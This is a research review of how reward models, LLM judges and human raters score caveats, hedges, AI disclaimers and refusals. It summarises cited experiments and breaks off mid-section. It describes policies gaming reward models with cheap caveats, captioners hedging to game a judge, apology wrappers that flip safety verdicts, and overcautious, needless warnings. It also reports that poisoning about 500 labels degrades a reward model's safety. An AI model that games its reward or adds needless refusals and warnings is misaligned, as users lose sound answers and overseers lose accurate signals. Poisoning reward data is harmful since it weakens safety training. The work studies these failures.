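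They also tested whether changing a feature's weight changes the scores. They picked the feature most associated with preferred responses in a set of safety comparisons, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored a separate benchmark. Scores for the preferred answers to safety prompts rose clearly, and the other scores barely changed. So a single feature can control part of a reward model's preference for safe answers. The experiment changed the reward model, not the responses, so it doesn't measure how adding a sentence to a response would change its score.

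Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, applied the same tool to reward models trained specifically on safety comparisons. They trained two small models on about 102,000 preference pairs and ranked 16,384 features by how differently they activated on the preferred and rejected responses. GPT-4o described the top feature as covering content that involves or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory themes. By the researchers' formula, the feature's positive score means it was more active on preferred responses. That makes sense if those responses named the harm in order to reject it, as a refusal or warning does, but GPT-4o's description doesn't distinguish rejecting harm from promoting it. Shi and colleagues did not test added caveats.

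Their data-poisoning experiment is more informative. They used 32 safety-related features to find the pairs that most strongly taught the reward model to prefer safe responses, then swapped the labels on about 500 of them, or 0.5% of the training data. The smaller model's accuracy on a set of safety comparisons fell from 92.3% to 83.1%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at about 89%. Swapping the same number of labels at random did no damage. A few hundred examples can therefore strongly affect how a reward model treats safety. Two reward models with nearly the same training data could treat safety warnings differently, so results from Skywork-V2-8B may not generalise.

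ArmoRM, an open reward model, computes separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and safety before combining them. A cost model scores how harmful a response is, so that developers can train a chatbot to be helpful and harmless with separate signals. Both would be natural to test, but there appears to be no published test that adds a caveat to otherwise unchanged answers and measures the change in ArmoRM's safety score or a cost model's output. The safety score's name isn't enough to predict the result, because safe answers in training data also tend to be polite, honest and well written, and the score could rise for any of those reasons.

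### Apologies and LLM judges

A reward model trained on an LLM judge's labels can learn the judge's tendencies, so tests of judges are also relevant. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges from five model families (Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral). Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxic language, sexual content and child abuse material, and various chatbots answered them.

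In the first test, each judge compared an answer, either harmful or harmless, with a copy that was identical except that it began "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." Judges had to pick the safer version or declare a tie, and a tie was always correct. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

Nine of the 11 judges clearly favoured the apology. Net preference, the share of comparisons the apologetic version won minus the share it lost, was 97 points for GPT-4 Turbo, 83 for GPT-4o, 67 for Claude 3 Haiku and 46 for Claude 3 Sonnet, with a median of 48 across all 11. Command R disfavoured the apology, at −49, and the larger Command R Plus was almost neutral, at −2. Larger judges were not consistently harder to sway, but preferences varied by developer. OpenAI's three judges had the three strongest preferences for the apology, and Cohere's two Command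 R models were the only ones that did not favour it.

Adding a sentence did not always help. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also appended a friendly offer of further help to the answers. No judge's net preference for it exceeded 10 points, and GPT-4 Turbo disfavoured it by 14 points. Refusal wording, which usually accompanies a safe answer, did sway the judges.

The second test was closer to normal use. Judges compared answers from two different chatbots, and the researchers added the apology to every answer from one of them. That chatbot's win rate rose by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and by 6 with the median judge, but fell by 8 with Command R. The effect shrank because the answers now differed in other ways. When two answers are otherwise identical, even a slight preference for an apology can decide every comparison. For the same reason, the win rates in the Skywork audit are better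 evidence of which version the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred than of how strongly it preferred it. A reward model's score difference avoids this problem because it measures the size of the preference directly.

Combining the verdicts of several judges reduced the effect but did not remove it. Judges that agreed more with human annotators were not consistently less susceptible to it, so a developer can't rely on an agreement score to rule out the problem.

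The apology is a poor model of a useful caveat because the chatbot says it won't answer and then does, sometimes harmfully. A judge that gives credit for the apology is treating a false statement as true. The experiment didn't test truthful safety warnings attached to sound answers. It also didn't test reward models trained on preference pairs, since the judges were general language models from 2024 instructed to compare safety.

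*Style Over Substance* (2026) extends the test to newer judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and two content moderation models, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. It reports that wrappers, meaning text placed around a reply without changing its content, can reverse a safety verdict. Its measure counts only replies that the judge first classified correctly, so every reversal is a new error caused by the wrapper. One of its grading prompts includes instructions to ignore tone and to treat a refusal followed by harmful detail as unsafe, which is the case that misled the 2024 judges. The verdicts are again "safe" or "unsafe", so they can't show how many points a reward model adds for a caveat.

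The table below lists each result with the weakness that most limits it. Effects are in reward points unless the table gives another unit.

| Kind of caveat | Scorer | Prompts | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral to a mental health professional | Skywork-V2-8B | Belief in a conspiracy theory | +2.46 to +3.20 | Many original answers may have been one-line refusals |
| AI disclaimer promising objectivity | Skywork-V2-8B | Political opinions | +1.16 to +1.33 | Triple spaces earned about as much |
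| Ethical warning as a reporting checklist | Skywork-V2-8B | Help with unethical behaviour | +0.58 to +2.07 | Describing how people get caught earned nearly as much |
| Medical referral | Skywork-V2-8B | Medical advice | No feature reached the final test | The search may never have proposed it |
| Warning with safer guidance | RM-Mistral-7B | Mostly general requests | Listed as a preference, with no size | The warning is not separate from the better advice |
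| Ethical language | Reward model of Zhang and colleagues | Benchmark responses | Positive weight (+0.000706) | The feature also responds to a stock closing line |
| Safety-related language | Reward models of Shi and colleagues | Safety comparisons | No test of added text | The features may reflect refusals more than caveats |
| Apology with an AI disclaimer, identical answers | 11 LLM judges | Safety prompts | Net preference from −49 to +97 points | The apology is false, and the judges are not reward models |
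| Apology with an AI disclaimer, answers from two chatbots | 11 LLM judges | Safety prompts | Win rate shift from −8 to +15 points | The judges date from 2024 |

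## Are expressions of uncertainty rewarded in the same way?

No, reward models usually score an answer lower when it opens with an admission of doubt, often by enough that a wrong answer stated without a hedge outscores a correct answer with one. The best evidence comes from Fein and colleagues, who added the same hedge to the start of thousands of short answers.

### The same answer with and without a hedge

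They tested five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-V2 family: Skywork-V2-8B, which started from Llama 3.1 8B, and two versions that started from Qwen3 language models with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The fourth, from the research institute AllenAI, also started from Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth is an older model that the OpenAssistant project made from the language model DeBERTa.

The test used about 27,000 questions from four sets with known answers: school maths (GSM8K-MC), exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU), factual questions with believable wrong options (PlausibleQA), and a mixture of 18 tasks (BigBench). Each answer took one of two forms, "The answer is X" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X."

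Consider a question in the style of the maths set. A baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 70, so how many are left? The correct answer is 26, and a careless pupil might say 34. Fein and colleagues argue that an unbiased reward model, if it is capable of the task, should rank the four possible answers in this order, from best to worst:

1. "The answer is 26."
2. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 26."
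3. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 34."
4. "The answer is 34."

Under this ranking, a hedge should lower the score of a correct answer, because it makes the reader check something that was right, but raise the score of a wrong answer, because it at least gives the reader a reason to check.

On the maths questions, Skywork-V2-8B departed from this order in two places. It scored the hedged wrong answer above the direct wrong answer only 0.7% of the time, so in our example "The answer is 34" would almost always score higher than the hedged version. It also scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time, so on most of these questions sounding certain raised the score more than being correct did.

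The table gives results for all five models. The second and third columns are averages over the four question sets. The second column equals the third plus the published drop. The last column shows the lowest and highest rates among the four sets.

| Reward model | Correct answer beats wrong one, both direct | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong one | Drop (points) | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong one |
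|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-8B | 73% | 46% | 27.1 | 1% to 10% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 76% | 53% | 23.1 | 3% to 24% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 59% | 28% | 30.6 | 2% to 10% |
| AllenAI | 75% | 52% | 22.6 | 6% to 63% |
| DeBERTa | 50% | 40% | 9.4 | 27% to 39% |

The average drop in accuracy is 22.6 percentage points. DeBERTa has the smallest drop, but it was already no better than chance when both answers were direct.

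The last column alone is weak evidence of how large the penalty is, since even a tiny penalty would decide between otherwise identical answers. The drop in accuracy is stronger evidence, because there the penalty has to outweigh the score gap between a correct answer and a wrong one. But it doesn't give the penalty's size in reward points, and the score gap between two one-line answers may be small.

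In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the model tended to score the direct wrong answer above the hedged one. The exception is AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, which scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time. Its scoring of hedges there was close to sensible. When it had ranked the two direct answers correctly, it scored the direct form of the correct answer above the hedged form 84.6% of the time. When it had ranked them wrongly, and so was presumably uncertain about the correct answer, that figure fell to 23.5%. Skywork-V2-8B's figures on the same questions differed much less, at 98.8% and 87.2%. The penalty for hedging is therefore not a fixed property of reward models, and it seems at least partly separable from their knowledge, since Fein and colleagues could shrink it by editing the models' internal states.

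A uniform penalty matters for training because it removes any reason to admit doubt. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a hand-written reward with the same order as the ideal ranking. A correct answer earns 5 points, or 3.5 if the policy marks it as uncertain, and a wrong answer earns −2, or 0 if marked. If the policy has a probability $p$ of being right, its average reward is

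$$\text{unmarked: } 5p - 2(1-p) = 7p - 2 \qquad \text{marked: } 3.5p$$

Marking the answer as uncertain earns more reward than answering directly whenever $p$ is below 4/7, or about 57%. If a reward model instead takes one point off every hedged answer, right or wrong, the direct answer earns more at every value of $p$, and even a policy that is purely guessing does best by hiding its uncertainty.

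### Stated confidence levels

Leng, Huang and colleagues found a bias of this kind before Fein and colleagues did, in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024). They took responses from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, added a request for a confidence score from 0 to 10 to the prompt, and appended a line such as "Confidence: 8" to each response. They scored the results with ArmoRM and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a chat model trained directly on preference pairs, which can also serve as a reward model.

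When two copies of a response differed only in this line, both scorers favoured the copy with a high number (7 to 10) over the one with a low number (0 to 3). This held both for responses that the benchmark labels as better and for those it labels as worse. In a harder test, the better response got the low number and the worse response the high one. The scorers then picked the worse response much more often, even though such pairs usually differ clearly in length, tone or correctness.

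A confidence score that the prompt asks for isn't quite a hedge, since a chatbot that writes "Confidence: 2" is following an instruction. The 2026 study used unrequested expressions of uncertainty in ordinary wording. Its questions had verifiable answers, whereas RewardBench mostly has preferences. It also covered newer reward models, including Skywork-V2-8B.

Fein and colleagues also repeated the confidence test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high", because some models gave particular numbers higher scores. For each question, they found which label gave the correct answer its highest score, then checked whether higher labels went with questions the reward model got right. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-V2-8B, 0.27 for AllenAI's model, 0.18 and 0.07 for the two Qwen3 versions, and zero for DeBERTa, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In the newer models, then, the preference for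 high confidence is weakly related to correctness. Skywork-V2-8B has the highest correlation but almost always scores hedged sentences lower, so results from confidence labels may not carry over to hedges in prose.

### Extra words can cost score too

Every caveat adds words. In the experiment with maths solutions, padding raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 49.5% to 83.7% but lowered the accuracy of all four newer models. AllenAI's fell from 81.2% to 56.2%, Skywork-V2-8B's from 75.2% to 67.7%, and the two Qwen3 versions fell by 12 and 14 points.

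The padding added about 306 words. If the loss grew in proportion to the number of words added, which nobody has checked, a 20-word caveat would lower these models' accuracy by 0.5 to 1.6 points, a small drop compared with the hedge penalty.

The reversal doesn't hold everywhere, either. Fein and colleagues also sampled 64 answers to each of several hundred general requests and correlated score with length among the answers to each request. The correlation was slightly positive for all three Skywork models (0.07 to 0.13) and slightly negative only for AllenAI's (−0.06). Newer reward models seem to score padded maths solutions lower but still score longer answers slightly higher elsewhere. It is unclear which pattern applies to a referral at the end of a health answer.

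Length probably doesn't explain the hedge penalty either. The hedge adds only seven words, and DeBERTa, which strongly favours wordy solutions, still scored hedged wrong answers lower on all four question sets. The experiment didn't include a neutral opening of the same length, which would have tested this directly.

Developers can also penalize length during training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama chat model against Skywork-V2-8B and subtracted 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A 30-token caveat would therefore lose 1.2 or 2.4 points. The larger penalty would cancel nearly all of the smallest gain from the mental health referral under the same reward model.

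With the higher length penalty, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens. The policy's stated confidence in its trivia answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy fell from 56% to 41%. Lamparth and colleagues think that a length penalty removes hedging, which the reward model already scores low, but they didn't count hedges, so this remains an inference. In their control runs, which had no length penalty, 600 steps of training against Skywork-V2-8B did not change the policy's stated confidence. Either the reward model's penalty on hedges was too weak to matter over so short a run, or few of the training prompts called for hedging.

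### Why might a referral gain and a hedge lose?

Skywork-V2-8B, which appears in both sets of results, scored responses 2.5 to 3.2 points higher with a referral and lower with a hedge, so the contrast doesn't come from comparing different reward models.

One plausible explanation is that only one of the two caveats casts doubt on the answer. "I'm not entirely sure" is evidence that the answer may be wrong, so a reward model trained to predict which answer people prefer may treat it as a sign of a poor answer. "Consider speaking to a professional" doesn't weaken any of the answer's claims, and it gives the user something to do.

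This is a hypothesis. No published study appears to have added a hedge and a referral to the same answers, and Lamparth and colleagues note that the Skywork audit didn't measure expressed confidence. The two experiments differ in several other ways:

- The hedge went in front of complete one-line answers to factual questions. At least some of the referrals went into bare refusals.
- The hedge was a fixed phrase, repeated word for word, while a language model fitted each referral to its answer.
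- The factual questions had one right answer that the reward model often knew, so doubt was out of place. Users who believed in a conspiracy theory may have given a referral more point.

Any of these could produce the contrast without a general rule about hedges and referrals. The audit also found a result that fits the hypothesis poorly. On political questions, Skywork-V2-8B gave higher scores to answers that said what would change the assistant's view, even though saying this admits that the view could be wrong. Perhaps the model doesn't penalize these statements because they also give reasons, or because a tentative opinion looks more thoughtful than a tentative answer to an arithmetic problem.

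The effect of hedging also depends on the type of scorer. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains image captioners with a judge that compares claims, and it needed a safeguard against captioners that hedge systematically to game the judge. Its rule allows a number of words like "possibly" and "might" based on the caption's length, and multiplies the reward by $e^{-0.1}$ (about 0.905) for each one above that limit, so five excess hedges cut the reward by 39%. Without this penalty, hedging probably raises the reward because "possibly a dog" is harder to mark as false than "a dog". A reward model that gives one overall score doesn't have this weakness and, if anything, scores hedged answers too low.

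A direct test would take health questions with known answers and score four versions of each answer: unchanged, with a hedge, with a referral, and with a neutral sentence of the same length. All three additions should go in the same place. If the hypothesis is right, the version with the hedge should score lower than the one with the neutral sentence, and the version with the referral shouldn't. The test could also include a referral that implies doubt, such as "Please check this dose with a pharmacist, as I may have it wrong." If that line lowers the score and a plain referral doesn't, the admission of doubt is responsible.

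Until someone runs that test, the claim that reward models favor caveats appears wrong for at least one of the five kinds, hedges. A developer who believed the claim and subtracted points for every caveat would increase the existing penalty on hedges, which would further discourage the policy from indicating when it is guessing.

The two tendencies could also combine. A reward model that penalises doubt and rewards referrals would favour an answer that sounds certain and ends with a referral. "Ibuprofen is fine with warfarin. Please consult your doctor" might outscore "I'm not entirely sure, but I think ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin", although the first is dangerous and the second is correct. Nobody has published a test of such a pair.

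## Do the people who rate responses prefer caveats?

People who rate responses mostly don't prefer caveats. When they compare ordinary chat answers, they show no measurable preference for general caution phrases, and they rate answers lower for AI disclaimers, hedges and refusals. Raters do choose the more careful answer to dangerous requests, but the other answer often helps someone do harm. So if a reward model scores responses higher for caveats, its developers can't assume that this reflects what most people wanted.

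### Caution phrases in the PRISM ratings

The most direct evidence comes from PRISM, a public dataset of ratings collected in late 2023 from crowdworkers living in 35 countries. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, read answers from up to four chatbots and rated each answer from 1 to 100. Some conversations could be on any topic, and others were about values or controversial subjects.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed the ratings that 1,396 participants gave to 29,347 answers from 21 chatbots. They compared each answer only with other answers to the same prompt and adjusted for which chatbot wrote it and where it appeared on the screen. These steps address the two main problems with the naive method, differences in prompt risk and chatbot quality. The table shows how the rating changed when a feature increased by one standard deviation (roughly a typical difference between answers to the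 same prompt), with the other features held fixed.

| Feature | Change in rating (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | 0.31 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 | 0.19 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | 0.19 |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 | 0.16 |
| Refusal or AI-disclaimer phrases | −2.14 | 0.20 |

The figure for caution phrases is indistinguishable from zero, with a margin of error from about −0.3 to +0.4 points. By comparison, a participant's ratings of the answers to one prompt typically spanned 52 points.

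Caution phrases didn't make answers seem safer, either. After each conversation, participants rated their favourite answer on seven qualities, including safety. The standardised association between caution phrases and perceived safety was −0.01, where 0 means no link. The best predictor of perceived safety was coherence, meaning that the answer wasn't cut off or repetitive, at only 0.04. The favourites averaged 85 out of 100 for safety, which left little room for any feature to raise the score. Participants who put safety high among their priorities did give higher ratings to chatbots that other people had perceived as safe. They seem to have considered safety in their ratings without treating phrases like "please be careful" as a sign of it.

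These are associations in existing ratings. Nobody added a caveat to an answer and asked the same person to rate it again, and the chatbots are now three years old. The list of caution phrases is crude. It includes "consult a", "not a substitute" and "hotline", but also single words such as "risk" and "ethical", so an answer about ethical investing counts as cautious. Errors like this usually pull an estimate towards zero. The list also pools referrals, safety warnings and ethical warnings, and doesn't separate warnings that suited the question from those that didn't. A length limit stopped 12.9% of the answers mid-sentence, which would have cut off any closing referral.

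The penalty for refusal and disclaimer phrases is harder to explain away, although some of the 2.14 points must come from refusals because the feature counts both. The penalty was about 1.2 points smaller in conversations about controversial topics, perhaps because participants thought it more reasonable for a chatbot not to take a side on them.

### What the extra words are worth

Length had the largest effect on ratings, and every caveat adds length. Chen and colleagues measure length on a logarithmic scale, so the same sentence counts for more in a short answer than in a long one. As an illustration, suppose that one standard deviation of length means about 65% more words, which is 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. Adding 15 words to an answer of 57 words, the median in PRISM, would then predict a gain of

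$$\frac{\ln(72/57)}{0.5} \times 5.56 \approx 2.6 \text{ points}$$

The same 15 words would add only about 0.5 points to a 300-word answer. If the content of a referral adds no points and the content of an AI disclaimer subtracts the full 2.14, the totals are as follows.

| Added sentence of 15 words | 57-word answer | 300-word answer |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | +2.6 | +0.5 |
| AI disclaimer | +0.5 | −1.6 |

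A caveat could therefore gain points overall even though raters give its content no credit or actively dislike it.

Real raters would probably give boilerplate less credit than this. They may have been rewarding the extra information that longer answers usually contain. But a reward model is trained only on their labels. If it learns to score longer answers higher, it may credit 15 words of boilerplate like 15 words of substance, and the credit would be greatest on very short answers. That would fit the Skywork audit, where the referral was added to at least some one-line refusals. It fits less well with the newer reward models that score padded maths solutions lower, so this explanation is more convincing for reward models whose developers did nothing about length.

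### Chat votes and safety comparisons

PRISM is only one collection, and raters elsewhere had different prompts and reasons for rating. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, compared seven collections without choosing the features in advance. They turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted one response's list from the other's, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences to find features. A language model then described each feature in words. They estimated how much more often a response with the feature wins, holding the difference in word count constant.

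The table gives the results on caveats. Arena is a public website where users enter prompts and vote between two chatbots' answers. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF is a safety dataset, and Tulu 3 combines data from several sources.

| Collection | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing, including disclaimers | −21 | 22% |
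| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| PRISM | Doesn't mention being an AI | +8 | 15% |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
| Tulu 3 | Talks about being an AI and its limits | −20 | 10% |
| Tulu 3 | Fulfils requests that break content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 | 15% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
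| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |

AI disclaimers and hedges do badly nearly everywhere, including in HH-RLHF, where one might expect raters to like caution. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF may simply learn to avoid uncertainty. This is a plausible origin for the penalty that reward models put on "I'm not entirely sure", since the people labelling the pairs had the same tendency. (In fairness to the raters, many of the uncertain answers gave no information at all.)

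The collections differ on refusals. Arena users vote against them, often in favour of sexual or otherwise harmful text, while raters in the two safety collections reject answers that comply with harmful requests. The safety raters' choices don't show that they like caveats, because a rater can reject instructions for concealing a crime without wanting a sound answer on headache tablets to end with "consult your doctor".

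The two could still be connected through vocabulary. If the preferred answers in safety comparisons tend to contain words like "illegal", "harmful" and "seek help", a reward model may learn to score those words higher wherever they occur. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) shows the first half of this process. The researchers compared two OpenAssistant reward models built on DeBERTa, one before training on HH-RLHF and one after. GPT-4 Turbo tagged the texts for 19 features, and the researchers estimated how much each feature added to the score. Before training, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2, and the reward for refusing rose too. They didn't test whether a stray safety warning on a harmless answer also scored higher.

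A reward model's behaviour can change a great deal depending on which preference data it is trained on. Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on Arena votes, and it picked the safe response in only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would get 25%. When they reversed the labels on the 1,000 Arena pairs that most strongly showed voters' dislike of refusals, accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, and the other scores stayed within the margin of error. Developers commonly mix several preference datasets, so how their reward model treats cautious text may depend on the proportions.

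In Community Alignment, a dataset in which people choose among answers expressing different values, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 points less often. The examples suggest that they lost because sustainability was irrelevant to the question. A beginner who wanted help building a website, for instance, got advice on hosting companies that use renewable energy. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely reason, since about three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centre or left. An ethical warning would probably also lose if the question didn't raise the issue. A reward model could carry the penalty over to questions where the user needs the warning or the advice on sustainability.

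### Ethical considerations and length

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, tested a fixed list of 40 traits instead. For each pair of responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the one that showed more of each trait, and the researchers checked how often raters had preferred that response. They used PRISM, Arena and MultiPref, a collection of about 10,000 comparisons that experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all labelled. The percentages below are converted from their agreement scores for human raters, and 50% means that the trait made no difference.

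| Response with more of this trait | MultiPref | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 68% | 58% | 64% |
| Ethical considerations | 66% | 49% | 64% |
| Admits limits or uncertainty | 53% | 41% | 48% |
| Avoidant tone | 49% | 17% | 41% |
| Refuses to answer | 59% | 13% | 34% |

Length may explain why the second row seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that caution phrases earned no credit in the same PRISM data. Findeis and colleagues didn't control for length, and in PRISM and MultiPref the response with more ethical considerations won about as often as the longer response did, so extra words may account for most of its advantage. On Arena, longer responses won 58% of the time and those with more ethical considerations only 49%, so voters there seem to have disliked the ethical content enough to cancel the usual gain from length. Splitting the pairs by length would test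 these explanations.

Many of PRISM's prompts were also about subjects like abortion and religion, where an answer can hardly avoid ethics. In those cases, "ethical considerations" may be the answer itself rather than a caveat.

The 59% figure for refusals in MultiPref comes from only about 5% of the pairs. In PRISM, 16% of pairs differed on refusal, which is one reason reward models trained on similar-looking datasets can learn different preferences about caution.

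### How labelling instructions can create the preference

Arena voters and PRISM participants judged answers to their own questions, whereas paid labellers often judge answers to other people's questions, follow written instructions and have their work checked. Each of these differences could make paid labellers favour caveats more than a user would.

A labeller told to choose the less harmful response can't count a needless referral against an answer, because the referral wastes the reader's time without endangering anyone. If two answers are otherwise equally safe, the labeller will choose the one with the referral. PRISM's survey described safety in this one-sided way, as producing responses that "are safe and do not risk harm". But its participants gave each answer a single overall rating, so they could count wasted words against it.

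Checking adds an incentive. Suppose a labeller thinks there is a probability $q$ that a question conceals a real danger. Choosing the answer without a warning costs the labeller $M$ if there was a danger, and choosing the answer with a warning costs $N$ if there wasn't. The labeller does better by choosing the warning whenever

$$qM > (1-q)N, \quad \text{that is, whenever} \quad q > \frac{N}{M+N}$$

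If a reviewer considers a missing warning and a needless one equally bad, a labeller would choose the response with the warning when they think there is more than a 50% chance it is needed. If the reviewer treats a missing warning as 19 times as bad, that threshold falls to 5%. The labeller would then choose the warning on nearly every medical question, even when they privately think it is pointless. A reward model trained on these labels would learn that medical answers should include warnings, but it would learn little about which answers need them.

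A 19-to-1 ratio may be right when leaving out the warning could lead to someone's death. The formula describes an incentive, but nobody seems to have measured how strongly that incentive affects labellers.

Even if specialist safety raters judge every pair well, their ratings could teach a reward model to favor warnings where they aren't needed. These raters mostly see prompts that people wrote to elicit harm, where a warning often does belong, and the reward model may apply what it learned from those prompts to questions about spreadsheets. In MultiPref, experts liked length and formatting somewhat less than non-experts did, and no caution-related trait was among the five on which the groups of labellers differed most. This is only a rough check, because MultiPref covers expertise in general and doesn't test safety specialists.

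Companies seldom publish the full instructions they give labellers, so most of the public evidence is indirect. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI report the clearest documented case, in which labellers sometimes favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline, even though the users might live anywhere. Most public written rules come from benchmarks, and these conflict. For example, *AILuminate* and *WildSEEK* differ on fixed footers.

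### When a language model writes the labels

Many developers now use an LLM judge to label some or all of their preference pairs. If LLM judges rate cautious wording higher than people do, a reward model could learn a preference for caveats that its human raters don't share. LLM judges may have this bias, since most of those in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiment favoured an answer that opened with a false apology. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites that result as a reason to grade mental-health conversations on defined clinical dimensions rather than on a general impression of safety.

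In MultiPref, GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same pairs as the human raters, so their preferences can be compared directly. It preferred the same traits, but more strongly. Findeis and colleagues measure this with a "strength" score from −1 to 1, which multiplies agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs to which the trait applies. The score for length was 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.30 to 0.32 for experts. For formal language, it was 0.17 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.10 to 0.13 for the human raters. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the model may follow simpler rules of thumb than people do.

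No trait related to caution appears among the five largest gaps, the smallest of which is 0.06, but the score can miss large differences in rare traits. Ethical considerations distinguished only 27% of the pairs, so a gap of just under 0.06 could still mean that GPT-4 Turbo chose the more ethical response 11 percentage points more often than some group of people did. Admissions of limits or uncertainty distinguished 14% of pairs, so the difference there could reach about 21 points. Refusals distinguished 5%, so almost any difference is possible. No published study appears to have directly measured how much people and LLM judges differ in their preference for cautious wording.

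Some evidence suggests otherwise. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes a judge that often missed the absence of warnings even though its prompt told it to check for them. For example, it passed answers that estimated someone's credit score in a single sentence with no caveat. In one case, it rated an English answer safe but its Hindi translation unsafe for lack of a warning. It was better at detecting suitable content than at detecting its absence. Such a judge wouldn't penalise an answer for lacking a warning when rating it alone, but the omission is much easier to detect when the answer is compared with one that includes a warning.

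A reward model trained on human labels doesn't always share the raters' preferences. In Revel and colleagues' experiment, the reward model still ranked 26% of the HH-RLHF pairs differently from the human label after training on them. GPT-4 Turbo tended to disagree with people on the same pairs. It agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched the human label both before and after training, but on only 34% of those where the reward model failed to match it both times. Revel and colleagues suspect that the two models share a notion of helpfulness and harmlessness that differs from the raters'. Careless human labels would produce the same pattern, and many of the disagreements may have been close calls, since GPT-4 Turbo saw no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs.

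How consistently raters apply a preference may matter as much as how strong it is. If people choose the version with a referral 52% of the time when two answers are otherwise identical, their labels correspond to a score gap of $\ln(0.52/0.48)$, or 0.08, under the Bradley–Terry model. An LLM judge with an equally slight preference might choose the referral 90% of the time, because it applies the same tie-breaker to every pair, while differences among human raters partly cancel out. The judge's labels would correspond to a gap of $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2, so a reward model trained on them would treat a mild preference as a strong one.

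## How does a language model learn to add caveats, and do deployed models show it?

A policy learns to add a caveat when doing so raises its score on many prompts and it already writes the caveat often enough for training to reinforce it. A bonus as large as the one Skywork-V2-8B gives the mental health referral could raise that referral from 6% of answers to about half. Skywork-V2-8B's bonus for an AI disclaimer would barely change how often the policy writes one, because the bonus is smaller and the disclaimer is so rare to begin with. Policies have become overcautious under a reward model in published training runs, but nobody counted caveats separately in those runs. Current chatbots recommend a professional in most answers to health questions and seldom add an AI disclaimer. Their developers could have produced this pattern in several ways.

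### Why a caveat is a cheap way to raise the score

A policy can learn to add "Please speak to a professional" more easily than it can learn to give correct drug doses, because the phrase fits thousands of prompts and requires no knowledge. Getting a dose right takes knowledge that the policy may not have, and the right dose for one drug brings no reward on a question about another. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) make the same argument in *From Lists to Emojis* about bold text and lists, which a policy can add far more easily than it can improve an answer's content.

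The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how far this goes. Let $b$ be the strength of that penalty (the constant $\lambda$ in the training formula given earlier), $\pi_0$ the starting policy and $\pi$ the policy in training. For a single prompt, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; b \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average score and the second is the drift. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the total, so the quantity $r(y) - b \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ must be the same for every response. Solving for $\pi$ gives

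$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/b}$$

The best policy therefore weights each response by its starting probability times $e^{\text{score}/b}$. Now take two versions of one answer, with and without a caveat, and suppose the caveat adds $d$ points whatever the answer. The score of the answer itself cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{with})}{\pi^*(\text{without})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{with})}{\pi_0(\text{without})} \times e^{d/b}$$

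If the starting model adds the caveat equally often to strong and weak answers, a bonus of $d$ also multiplies the caveat's overall odds by $e^{d/b}$.

The formula also gives the penalty for always writing a particular sentence. If the starting model writes that sentence in a share $p$ of its answers, the penalty is $b \ln(1/p)$ points. At $b = 1$, that is 2.8 points for a sentence in 6% of answers and 5.5 points for one in 0.4%.

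### What the Skywork bonuses would do

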